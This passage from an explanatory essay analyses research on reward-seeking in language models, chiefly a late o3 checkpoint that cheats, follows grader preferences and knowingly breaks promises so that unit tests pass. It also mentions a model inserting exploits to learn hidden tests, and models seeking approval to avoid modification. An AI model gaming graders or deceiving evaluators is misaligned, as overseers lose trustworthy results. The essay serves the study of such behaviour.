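A change to the training prompt supports this reading. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but it showed much less of the other misbehaviour. The reward and the rewarded actions were the same, but the model generalised differently. This fits Turner's account well, because training reinforced whatever led the model to cheat, which the prompt had changed. Højmark and colleagues point out that this isn't a complete remedy, citing later work in which similar prompts still led to undesirable generalisation.

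### An objective, a habit or a cue?

Some apparent reward-seeking is a response to the prompt. In one example, a user asks a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model answers 4. It may be pursuing a high score, or it may treat any text about grading as an instruction. The second explanation doesn't account for the main experiments, where the model learned what the grader rewards from training on the documents, not from the prompt. The prompt could still cue the model to consider graders, since a short coding problem closely resembles a training task. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and do not assume that a model that seeks reward in coding will also do so in conversation.

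A fixed habit of breaking promises can't explain the results either, because the late checkpoint nearly stopped breaking them when its beliefs about the grader changed. A more flexible habit might explain the coding-style results. To choose between single and double quotation marks, the model only has to recall which the grader scores higher and write it, without searching or comparing outcomes.

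The broken promises look more like planning. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint considers admitting that it can't do the task. It predicts that the unit tests would then fail and that the grader would mark the attempt as a failure. It decides to make the promise, break it and finish the job. The model has compared two plans by their predicted scores, which is the plan-evaluating strategy with the grader's verdict as $U$. One chosen transcript is weak evidence about the usual process, and written reasoning doesn't always determine what a model does. On the targeted tests, the early and late checkpoints both wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of responses, so the amount of such writing doesn't explain why they behaved differently.

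Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle the question. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic detected signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers steered Claude Fable 5's activations against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation. A planner that values its score would use it, but so would a model that had only learned a habit of checking what the grader rewards.

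Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

Even if the late o3 checkpoint was planning for a high score, the score needn't have been its final goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same experiments, defines reward-seeking to include both a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval in order to avoid modification. Both would break the promise when they thought the grader rewarded breaking it. Cotra's claim about behaviour therefore has some direct support, but the question she left open about values hasn't been settled.

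The late checkpoint's behaviour changes too readily in response to new beliefs to come from a collection of fixed rules, and its concern with the grader varies too much between tasks to look like a single outermost goal. Of the four kinds of agent, it most resembles a patchwork in which one part, the pursuit of a good grade, gains influence as reinforcement learning continues and controls behaviour when a situation looks like a test. In such situations, this pursuit probably works as a mesa-objective, at least when the model has to choose between plans. Simpler cases, such as the choice of quotation marks, could be explained equally well by a habit of recalling and following the grader's preferences.
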